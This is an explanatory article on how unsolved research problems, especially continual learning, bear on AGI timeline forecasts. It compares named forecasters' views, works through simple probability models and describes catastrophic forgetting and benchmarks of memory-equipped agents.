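# Research obstacles and near-term AGI timelines: how unsolved problems bear on forecasts

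## What an AGI timeline is and what counts as a research obstacle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, even between people who agree about what current systems cannot do. For example, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think today's models lack continual learning, the ability to improve lastingly from experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities, as people do in a new job. In an April 2026 interview, transcribed as Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis called continual learning "still unsolved" and said AGI would require it. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Bouchard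 (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000 and says the missing knowledge may take more than a century to find.

Bouchard argues that AGI will arrive later because research problems remain unsolved, which is the argument from obstacles. Hassabis names much the same problems but does not draw that conclusion. Whether the argument holds depends first on what AGI means, because a problem that prevents AGI under one definition may hardly matter under another.

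### What AGI would have to do

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive skills. It tests ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results, and each ability is worth ten points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A system with full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90, so this definition requires continual learning. It doesn't require motor skills or specialised professional know-how, so poor robot dexterity is not an obstacle to AGI under this definition.

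The score also depends on how the points are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a family of averages that depend on a parameter *p*. At *p* = 1 the result is still the plain average, so strength in mathematics can make up for a missing memory. As *p* falls, uneven scores lower the result more. If one treats the family as the standard power mean (raise each score to the power *p*, average, then take the *p*-th root), GPT-5's score of 57 drops to about 49 at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the single zero for memory makes the whole score zero.

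Defining AGI by the work it can do changes the list of obstacles. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mostly use AGI to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's founding charter. Under this definition, continual learning matters only to the extent that jobs require it, and because the definition covers only "most" work, a system could qualify without doing the jobs that require it most. Reliability matters more, because employers pay for finished work.

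Surveys of AI researchers often use a stricter milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma and colleagues describe as machines outperforming humans at every task. Under that definition, any lasting weakness is an obstacle. Elsewhere, their report defines the milestone much more loosely, as performing most human professions at the level of a typical person. They had language models draft most of the report and then checked it, and this inconsistency is a reason to check a survey's original question before using its dates. In a 2023 survey that the report cites, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that the machines be put to use in the economy. The 69-year gap between the two dates does not reflect anyone's view of a particular research problem.

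Hassabis also sets a high bar. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he asks for every human cognitive capability, including the kind of creativity that produced general relativity. He also asks for physical intelligence, which puts robotics among the obstacles. Under Bouchard's definition, a system that cannot learn new things quickly from only a few examples is not generally intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise favours speed of adaptation to new tasks as a measure of intelligence. If the definition requires fast learning, slow learning is necessarily an obstacle, and the only open questions are how large the shortfall is and how long it will last.

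### A timeline is a distribution

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. People usually give only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives two points on such a distribution. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the well-educated-adult definition, put a 50% chance on a company publicly releasing a model that scores above 95 on that definition's scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When he wrote in October 2025, his median was a little over three years away, and his probability of arrival within five years was a little under 80%. He did not say how the remaining 20% is distributed after 2030.

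The median alone can mislead a government planning for the next five years, because forecasts with the same median can give very different probabilities for that period. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of twenty years from now. One thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already. That chance must be about 3.4% a year to reach 50% in twenty years, which gives 16% within the first five. The other is certain that the work will take at least fifteen years, and so gives AGI no chance of arriving in the first five.

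Public forecasts rarely include this much detail. A forecast of "two to three years" has no probability attached. Bouchard gives a number for the early part of the distribution but declines to name a median. This is coherent, but it makes the forecast harder to compare with Hassabis's than the headline contrast suggests.

### Research problems, resource limits and slow adoption

A research obstacle is a capability that AI lacks and that nobody yet knows how to supply. It is usually contrasted with scaling, which means improving models with more computation, data and training under known methods. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a missing capability is a research obstacle or will come from scaling, because scaling sometimes produces abilities that nobody knew how to design. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling itself involves innovation.

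Resource limits, such as shortages of chips, power, data or money, also delay AI. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a news article in Chinese, Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck in April, the same month he called continual learning unsolved. Bouchard also argues from both kinds of difficulty. On resource limits, Bouchard cites calculations by the philosopher Toby Ord and writes that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for language models by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world now generates in a year. Bouchard thinks learning from video, by contrast, remains unsolved because researchers lack an idea, even though they have enough computation and footage.

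Some obstacles are partly resource limits and partly research problems. Almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist, largely because of privacy, and Bouchard asks how a system that needs a thousand times more data than a person could ever learn to be a therapist. The shortage matters only because the system needs so much data, since a trainee therapist manages with the few cases available. If researchers found a way for systems to learn from few examples, this resource limit would largely go away.

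Slow adoption is a separate matter. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably changes society. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. From here on, "AGI timeline" refers only to when the capability first exists, so an engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

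### The obstacles people name

In November 2025 Bouchard listed six research problems that stand between current AI and AGI. The table follows that list. The sandwich example is Bouchard's, and the plant example comes from *Continual Learning*, an essay on the same gap.

| Obstacle | The ability in question | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | The system goes on improving from experience after its release and keeps its earlier abilities. | A home robot without it cannot remember which plants it watered last week. |
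| Data efficiency | The system learns something from a handful of examples or trials. | A child who has met two dogs can point out a third; an image classifier may need hundreds of labelled photographs. |
| Generalization | The system performs well on cases unlike those it saw in training. | Someone who learned to drive in summer slows down on the first snow without having practised it. |
| Reliability | The system gets a task right almost every time. | If an assistant misreads one invoice in a hundred, someone still has to check all hundred. |
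| Hierarchical planning | The system breaks a goal into tasks, and those tasks into smaller ones. | Making a sandwich means fetching bread, which means walking to the kitchen, which means stepping over the cat. |
| Learning from video, or world models | The system picks up how the physical world behaves by watching it. | Anyone who sees a glass slide past the edge of a table knows what comes next. |

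Data efficiency is the easiest of these to quantify. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II, first imitated a large set of human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Bouchard compares this with a human professional, deliberately exaggerating the human's practice to sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35. That is about 23 years of play, so the human learned more than 2,500 times faster. The comparison covers only one program and one game, and it leaves out whatever the player had already gained from evolution and ordinary life.

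Bouchard rightly warns against confusing a wider range of abilities with better generalization. A model can do more things because its developers trained it on more things, without generalizing any better. The test of generalization is how a model performs on tasks outside its training data, and it is hard to tell which tasks those are when the model was trained on much of the internet.

Other lists overlap only partly with Bouchard's. Khoja and Hiscott name visual reasoning, world modelling, hallucination (confident false answers), memory for spatial navigation, and continual learning, but have no separate entry for data efficiency or hierarchical planning. Hassabis's list in Kantrowitz has continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can attend to at once), and long-term reasoning and planning; he also calls world models essential. Tom's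 Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* adds consistency, which is close to Bouchard's reliability. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the AI researcher Joscha Bach complains that models need the whole internet to learn what they know, which is a point about data efficiency. Ben Goertzel, another veteran of the field, says they lack a creative spark, which isn't on Bouchard's list.

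*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and proposes to compare AI with people on each. Google's announcement of a contest to build the tests, also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, picks out five of them: learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google chose these five because the evaluation gap there is largest, which means that good tests are missing, whether or not models are weak at them.

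Continual learning, under one name or another, is on nearly every list of missing abilities. That makes it the natural test case.

### The argument in four premises

With continual learning as the example, the argument from obstacles runs as follows.

1. Gap: today's AI cannot learn continually.
2. Necessity: AGI needs continual learning.
3. Novelty: continual learning requires a new idea, beyond more scaling and ordinary engineering.
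4. Duration: finding that idea and building it into working systems will take long.

Therefore AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

One can reject any step of this argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, denies that there is any gap between current AI and AGI. He tells Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. His claim depends on separating how general a system is from how good it is. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems tested in 2025 do not meet the well-educated-adult standard, which requires parity across the whole profile of abilities. A narrower objection would deny that one particular obstacle remains, for instance by claiming that a model with good stored notes already learns on the job.

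Someone who denies necessity accepts that the ability is missing but argues that AGI doesn't need it. For example, a company could perhaps retrain its model every few months on what the deployed copies had encountered, and that might be enough for most paid work. This argument could work under the economic definition of AGI, but not under the well-educated-adult definition.

Some people argue that known methods, rather than novel ones, can supply abilities that AI still lacks. Khoja and Hiscott expect "business-as-usual" research and engineering to supply all of them except continual learning. On continual learning, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, a newspaper column in Mint, suggests that probably only safety worries keep companies from releasing models that update themselves. One part of the problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old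 skills as it learns new ones. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he and his colleagues already have. If he is right, at least that part needs no further discovery.

The remaining premise is about how long a solution will take. Khoja and Hiscott accept that continual learning needs a breakthrough, but they expect one about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, much smaller than the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Hassabis also leans towards needing "one or two more" big breakthroughs but evidently expects them soon, so this is where he disagrees with Bouchard. For learning from video, Bouchard's premise is that nobody knows when the solution will come. That is different from saying it will take a long time, and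 the two premises support differently shaped timelines.

The argument also requires the obstacle to mean the same thing in all four lines. Hassabis describes the ideal as a technique that changes the model itself over time, and it is easy to grant that current systems lack this. But AGI plausibly needs only to retain what it learns, by whatever mechanism. If the premise about what is missing uses the strict sense and the premise about what AGI needs uses the looser one, the conclusion does not follow.

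Finally, people can be more or less confident in each premise. Suppose someone thinks the gap is 80% likely and gives each of the three later premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Another obstacle or a shortage of electricity could still delay AGI if any premise fails, so the remaining 59% is not the probability of early AGI.

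## Do people who see serious obstacles expect AGI later?

People who think current AI lacks something fundamental mostly expect AGI later than people who think known methods will be enough, but the two beliefs are only loosely related. Hassabis and Khoja, for example, name many of the same missing abilities as the sceptics but still expect AGI around 2028 or 2029. No study appears to have measured how strong the relationship is.

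### Stated obstacles and stated dates

The table lists ten forecasts, roughly from the latest expected date to the earliest. They were made between October 2024 and November 2026, so "a decade" in one row and "two to three years" in another start from different dates.

| Who and when | Obstacle | Forecast | What the forecast is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarrow Bouchard, November 2025 | Slow learning, weak generalization, learning from video | Below 1 in 1,000 before the end of 2032 | AI that learns new things quickly from few examples |
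| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Panelists were asked separately what would enable or block AGI | Median 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, October 2025 | Doubts "over-predictions in the industry" | About a decade | AGI |
| Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, October 2024 | World models, sensory grounding, planning | "Several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer | Human-level AI |
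| Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, June 2026 | True invention in science and art, robotics | Not this decade | Every human cognitive capability, plus physical skill |
| Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, June 2025 | Continual learning | 50% by 2032 | AI that learns on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work |
| Adam Khoja, October 2025 | Continual learning, visual reasoning, hallucination | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 | A score above 95 on the well-educated-adult scale |
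| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Continual learning, memory, planning, consistency | Two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, January 2026 | Thinks ideas close to today's could supply continual learning | One to two years | Nobel-laureate level across multiple fields |
| Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, November 2026 | None reported with the forecast | 65% before 2028 | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks most people typically perform |

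The dates for LeCun and Amodei come from Sarma and colleagues. Khoja and Hiscott report Karpathy's forecast and Amodei's view of continual learning. The panel figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which also gives a median of 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than they would be without that assumption. The median panelist gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of that, or 40%, and their unconditional median must be later than 2050.

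Patel gives the fullest explanation of how a missing ability shaped his AGI timeline. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. He asked them to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the models didn't improve from one session to the next. A model would start giving good suggestions after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, then lose what it had learned when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

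Patel thinks that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gives even odds that AI will handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it will learn on the job by 2032. He doesn't consider 2032 far off, since OpenAI had only just released the first GPT seven years before he wrote.

### The same obstacle with different dates

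Two replies to Patel's essay accept that continual learning is missing. One is from a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. He gave a 50% chance that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research. The other is from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who shares Patel's rough date of 2032 for dramatic change but disagrees about how large the gap is. He thinks current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that both weaknesses are matters of degree and are already shrinking.

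The 2028 date in that exchange is no longer current. AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, now revises its forecasts regularly, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, moved them slightly earlier. The group's model starts from a narrower milestone than AGI, the "Automated Coder". An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

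Demis Hassabis has named much the same obstacles for almost two years, while his forecast for AGI has changed. In January 2025 he said AGI was three to five years away, and that systems still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). A year later, at Davos, he said five to ten years. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares that statement with one he made a few months afterwards, "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". By October 2026 he was saying two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal profile.

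In calendar years, Hassabis's window for AGI was 2028 to 2030 in January 2025, 2031 to 2036 a year later, and roughly 2028 to 2029 in October 2026. The newest forecast made headlines because it was shorter, but it nearly matches the one from January 2025. Hassabis claims to have been steadier. In April 2026 he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years and said the field was about on track with a prediction Legg made in 2010, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. These are remarks from interviews, so a shift of a year or two may mean little. Even so, his list of obstacles barely changed, so it cannot by itself explain why his date moved out by several years and then back. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

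Legg's forecast is less of an exception than it looks, because he is predicting something easier. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that in December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI, which includes exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. The business news site Inc. Russia (2026) gives his new figure as 65%. It says only "AGI", but it compares the 65% with his earlier 50%, which was for minimal AGI.

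Legg raised his estimate on 25 November 2026, during a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics that included a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Some of the other results, including a proposed theory of quantum gravity, were still unverified. A proof is good evidence that AI can do difficult mathematics, but not that a system can remember next month what it learned today. Legg's test for AGI would probably expose such a memory weakness, because a system passes only if teams of people with full access to it find no weak points after months of searching.

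### How a belief about obstacles changes a forecast

A simple calculation shows how much difference an obstacle could make. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose AGI has a 15% chance of arriving within five years if it needs a breakthrough and a 60% chance if it doesn't. If *q* is the probability that a breakthrough is needed, the overall chance of AGI within five years is

0.15 × *q* + 0.60 × (1 − *q*).

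Someone who thinks a breakthrough is only 20% likely to be needed gets a 51% chance of AGI within five years (0.03 + 0.48). Someone who thinks it is 80% likely to be needed gets 24% (0.12 + 0.12). Even if they agree about everything else, the first person would say AGI within five years is about as likely as not, and the second would call it unlikely.

The result depends just as much on how quickly the breakthrough would come, so someone can take an obstacle seriously and still have a short timeline. If the second person shared Hassabis's optimism about research and raised the 15% to 45%, the answer would become 0.36 + 0.12, or 48%, almost the same as for the person who doubts that a breakthrough is needed.

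An extreme forecast like Bouchard's in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* requires a lot of certainty. If we keep the 60% for the case where no breakthrough is needed, although Bouchard's period is about seven years rather than five, the probability that no breakthrough is needed must be below about 1 in 600 for the total to stay below 1 in 1,000. Bouchard would also have to be nearly certain that any breakthrough will come too late. The first requirement would be looser if the 60% were far too high, and Bouchard argues that it is, on the grounds that the electricity for further scaling won't exist. But then the forecast depends partly on a resource limit and less on the research obstacle.

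The same numbers also show why some people expect AGI either soon or much later. If *q* starts at 50% and five years pass without AGI, *q* rises to 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.20), or 68%, by Bayes' rule, because that outcome had an 85% chance if a breakthrough was needed and only a 40% chance if it wasn't. Patel expects a similar pattern for a different reason. The computation used to train leading systems has been growing more than fourfold a year. He thinks this growth cannot continue past 2030, so he expects the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply after that.

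### The mirror argument: no lasting obstacle in sight

Some people argue that AGI will arrive early because they see no serious obstacles to it. In early 2023, two people working on AI safety wrote that the problems they had once seen on the path to AGI had been solved one after another. They could think of no remaining problem that would take more than six months of serious effort to solve. They concluded that AGI had a significant chance of arriving in less than five years.

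In the two-branch calculation, if this argument persuades someone to lower *q* from 50% to 20%, their estimated chance of AGI within five years rises from about 38% to 51%. It can't raise that estimate above 60%, the chance assigned if no breakthrough is needed. A higher estimate requires a separate argument, about engineering, money and chips, that known methods will reach AGI quickly.

The argument also depends on how well people can see obstacles in advance. Researchers often discover what a system lacks only after it can do everything that comes before. The two authors asked readers whether they saw any major obstacle but told them not to name it, presumably to avoid helping developers, and this made the authors' claim harder to check. One reader named an obstacle anyway: coping robustly with situations unlike the training data. He pointed to self-driving cars, which companies had promised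 for 2021 or 2022 and he now thought might be decades away. Another reader replied that driverless cars were already on the road in a few cities.

Khoja and Hiscott make the argument more carefully, because they judge each missing ability separately and acknowledge that continual learning is the most uncertain, both in when it will be solved and how. Readers can check these judgments one by one, which they can't do with a bare claim that there are no obstacles.

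### Other explanations for the pattern

More demanding definitions of AGI partly explain why people who see more obstacles expect it later. Legg's minimal AGI would meet neither Hassabis's standard nor the Forecasting Research Institute's, and Legg expects full AGI to come years after minimal AGI. But Marcus rules out AGI this decade even though he says he shares the definition Hassabis gave at Davos. Definitions can explain the difference between their forecasts only if Hassabis has since lowered his standard.

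Reports of Hassabis's October forecast leave some room for that. Free Press Journal gives his definition as human-level cognition and doesn't mention the physical skill he asked for at Davos. His proposed "Einstein test" would still be severe for a system expected in 2028 or 2029, whichever of two differing accounts is right. Free Press Journal describes training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the system starts from the knowledge of 1901 and has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

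People may also settle on a date first and then look for obstacles, or a lack of them, to justify it. This is difficult to rule out from a single interview. One suspected case is Ajeya Cotra, who published an influential model in 2020 that put AGI around 2050 and later moved her estimate earlier. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying the changes came largely from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", rather than from events. The reader is suspicious that her thinking moved in the same direction as the mood around her, but concedes that her update came before ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues instead link the shift to faster progress in algorithms and computing than her model had assumed, though Cotra's own words are better evidence of why she changed her mind.

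The sceptical essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes the same charge against a whole community, describing people who repeat ever smaller numbers to each other. Sceptics can feel social pressure too. Bouchard admits he feels drawn towards other people's higher probabilities, but he resists this as herding. It helps to check whether someone's obstacles and dates change together. Hassabis's list of obstacles and his date did not, which suggests that something other than the list was moving his date, though not necessarily his peers' opinions.

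Both sides also have professional interests in the answer. The firms that spend the most on AI often make the boldest claims about timing, and Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the spending as independent support for those claims. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis, Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair since August, has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously. On the other side, LeCun promotes his own alternative to language models, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which would matter more if language models turned out to be a dead end. Marcus has argued for years that deep learning is hitting limits, so an early AGI built on it would embarrass him.

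A researcher's professional background can have a similar effect without any money at stake. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that neural network researchers spent decades hearing what their methods couldn't do, and then proved many of the doubters wrong. They may therefore dismiss new objections without examining them. A career in deep learning would then encourage people both to see fewer obstacles and to forecast earlier dates, producing the pattern in the table even if nobody based their forecast on obstacles. But this doesn't show that their views are wrong, since people who work closely with a method may also understand it best.

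The answer depends on who is asked and how. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a median of about 2033 in early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 a few months later. Part of the 17-year difference comes from definitions, because the Metaculus question sets a lower bar. The Institute's panel also includes economists and policy specialists, many of whom don't build AI systems. Surveys of AI researchers, on the other hand, overrepresent optimists, because people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to enter it.

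Question wording can matter as much as the choice of people. Sarma and colleagues find that different wordings of the same milestone can shift survey estimates by ten to fifteen years. An early question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the launch report for its panel, asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. The Institute revised its text after readers pointed out that this differs from asking how likely each description is to come true. Someone who is 60% sure of rapid progress might expect nearly the whole panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and almost nobody to choose it if it doesn't.

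### Has anyone measured both judgments in the same people?

The natural way to test the association is to ask many people which breakthroughs AGI needs and when they expect it, then compare each person's two answers. Several projects have come close to doing this, but none appears to have published the comparison.

One study interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about whether deep learning could lead to high-level machine intelligence, defined as an algorithm that matches average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. The experts suggested 40 limitations of deep learning, and the study traced their disagreement to five open scientific questions, including how systems form abstractions. Optimists tended to stress scale, while pessimists tended to stress the need for further insights. The interviews are evidence that experts differ sharply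 over whether something is missing, but they cannot show how far each limitation would change a forecast date, because the study aimed to map the disagreement about deep learning and used the milestone mainly to prompt discussion.

The writer Martin Ford interviewed leading researchers for a book and asked them about the obstacles to AGI and when they expected it. According to a reviewer quoted in Mind Matters (2019), some thought they already had most of the basic tools, while others thought many fundamental breakthroughs were still missing. Their dates also varied widely. Researchers whose work was grounded in deep learning tended to expect future progress to come from neural networks, which fits the explanation that professional background shapes these views. The group was small and hand-picked, so even a clear correlation between their answers would be weak evidence about the field.

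The Forecasting Research Institute is in the best position to answer this question properly, because the same 2026 survey asked its panelists for AGI timelines and for the factors that would enable or block AGI. If the institute matched the two sets of answers by person, it could check whether people who name research obstacles give later dates than people who name, say, regulation or a chip shortage.

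Sarma and colleagues link beliefs about obstacles to AGI dates by sorting experts into types. Those who think current architectures are sufficient, with incremental improvements, expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who think targeted innovations are needed expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. The report infers these dates from each view, so they are not evidence that people who hold the view give those dates. For example, LeCun, the report's leading example of someone who wants a new approach, calls for a fundamentally different architecture, but his October 2024 estimate of "several years if not a decade" could mean AGI before 2035.

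Their account of why experts disagree is more useful than the sorting. They identify three questions: whether scaling existing methods is enough, how fast AI would spread through the economy, and how quickly AI would improve once it matched people at key tasks. The speed of adoption doesn't affect when AGI arrives. The question about improvement matters more, because AI that speeds up AI research before AGI arrives would also shorten the search for whatever is missing. Patel and the *AI 2027* co-author disagreed about this. Wiblin (2026) adds another source of disagreement, the gap between AI's performance on well-specified tasks and on messy work such as running a real shop. He counts it among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

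A better survey would ask each person for the three numbers in the two-branch calculation: the probability that AGI needs a breakthrough, the chance of AGI within five years if it does, and the chance if it doesn't. Someone who answers 80%, 45% and 60% disagrees with Patel or Marcus mainly about the speed of research, while someone who answers 20%, 15% and 60% disagrees about whether the breakthrough is needed. Their overall forecasts would be three percentage points apart, so a survey that asked only for dates would barely distinguish them.

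## Is the capability missing, and does AGI need it?

The first two premises, that current AI lacks continual learning and that AGI needs it, are harder to judge than they sound because they depend on what counts as learning. Language models on sale today don't change in response to their users, but the software around them can keep notes. In several tests published in 2026, systems with notes got better with practice.

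### Why new learning overwrites old

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Each weight contributes to many abilities, so an adjustment that helps with a new task can worsen performance on an old one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989, and researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

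Even a network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can lose an old task while learning a new one. Suppose it multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results, and both weights start at 1. The inputs (1, 1) give 2, which is correct for the first task. The second task is to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, *b* has no effect on the output, so training changes only *a*, which rises to 3. The network now gets the second task right but outputs 4 on the first. The weights *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would handle both tasks, but training on the second task alone never finds them because it leaves *b* at 1.

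A model can learn a second task without losing the first if the trainer mixes in examples of the first. AI developers use this remedy too, and in the extreme case they retrain a model on all its old data plus the new, which is slow and expensive. Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* describes another popular technique, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a thin layer of new ones on top. The article compares this to sticking notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but couldn't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

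People forget too, but gradually. This is partly because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Language models don't divide learning this way, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger models forget more.

Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, partly because of forgetting and partly because malicious users could corrupt a model that updated itself on everyone's feedback. The absence of self-updating models from the market is therefore weaker evidence of a technical gap than it looks.

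### Learning in the weights and learning in notes

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, write the different ways of learning as a single update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and *s* is whatever the system keeps outside them, such as notes, saved procedures and records of past work. These are kept in the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes and instructions. The variable *e* is the experience available to learn from, including the system's actions, their results and any feedback. *U* is the procedure that turns the old θ and *s* into new ones, and *n* counts the updates.

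Suppose a bookkeeping agent posts a software licence to the wrong account and the client corrects it. The mistake and the correction make up *e*. One kind of *U* would train the model briefly on the correction, which changes θ. Another would write "this client books software as equipment" in a file, which changes *s* but not θ. The next time a licence arrives, the harness puts the note into the model's context window.

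Notes can't cause catastrophic forgetting, because they don't change the model's weights. They can still fail if the harness doesn't retrieve the right note, the note is wrong, or the client changes its policy and the note becomes out of date.

This gives two versions of the gap premise. If continual learning means changing θ after release, the frontier models people use today don't do it. The essay *Continual Learning* defends something close to this strict version, arguing that storing an experience differs from learning from it because learning requires a system to refine its internal representations and adapt to a changing world. But if continual learning means getting lastingly better at a job by any route, the size of the gap has to be measured. Zhao and colleagues take this broader view and divide continual learning into five tiers. They place current agents such as Codex and Claude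 Cowork on the first tier, where fixed rules determine what the system retains, but see signs of the second, where the agent decides what to retain. At the third, an agent would adapt how it learns to suit an unfamiliar field without people designing a new procedure for it.

### Do agents improve with practice?

The cleanest test is to run the same system with and without memory. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this in six domains: software engineering, radio-spectrum monitoring, disease outbreak studies, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Each has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working in it. In the database domain, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with cryptic table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent gets up to 15 exploratory queries per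 question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it helps to remember what the tables mean. Halfway through, the table names change and some of the agent's notes become wrong.

The benchmark's measure of learning is the normalised gain:

gain = (average score with memory − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

A system that averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. Measuring the gain this way removes most of the advantage of a model that was already good at the task.

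Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory method, using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. All twelve had a positive gain, from 6.2% to 25.4%. The best was Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its earlier work in context. Gains varied widely by domain. Sonnet 4.6 in the Claude Code harness reached 65.1% in sales forecasting and 43.6% in the database domain, while the top-ranked system barely improved at poker, software engineering or the outbreak studies. Experts had judged the structure of the outbreak studies learnable, but spurious correlations apparently misled every system. Systems also tended to keep wrong early conclusions even after feedback contradicted them.

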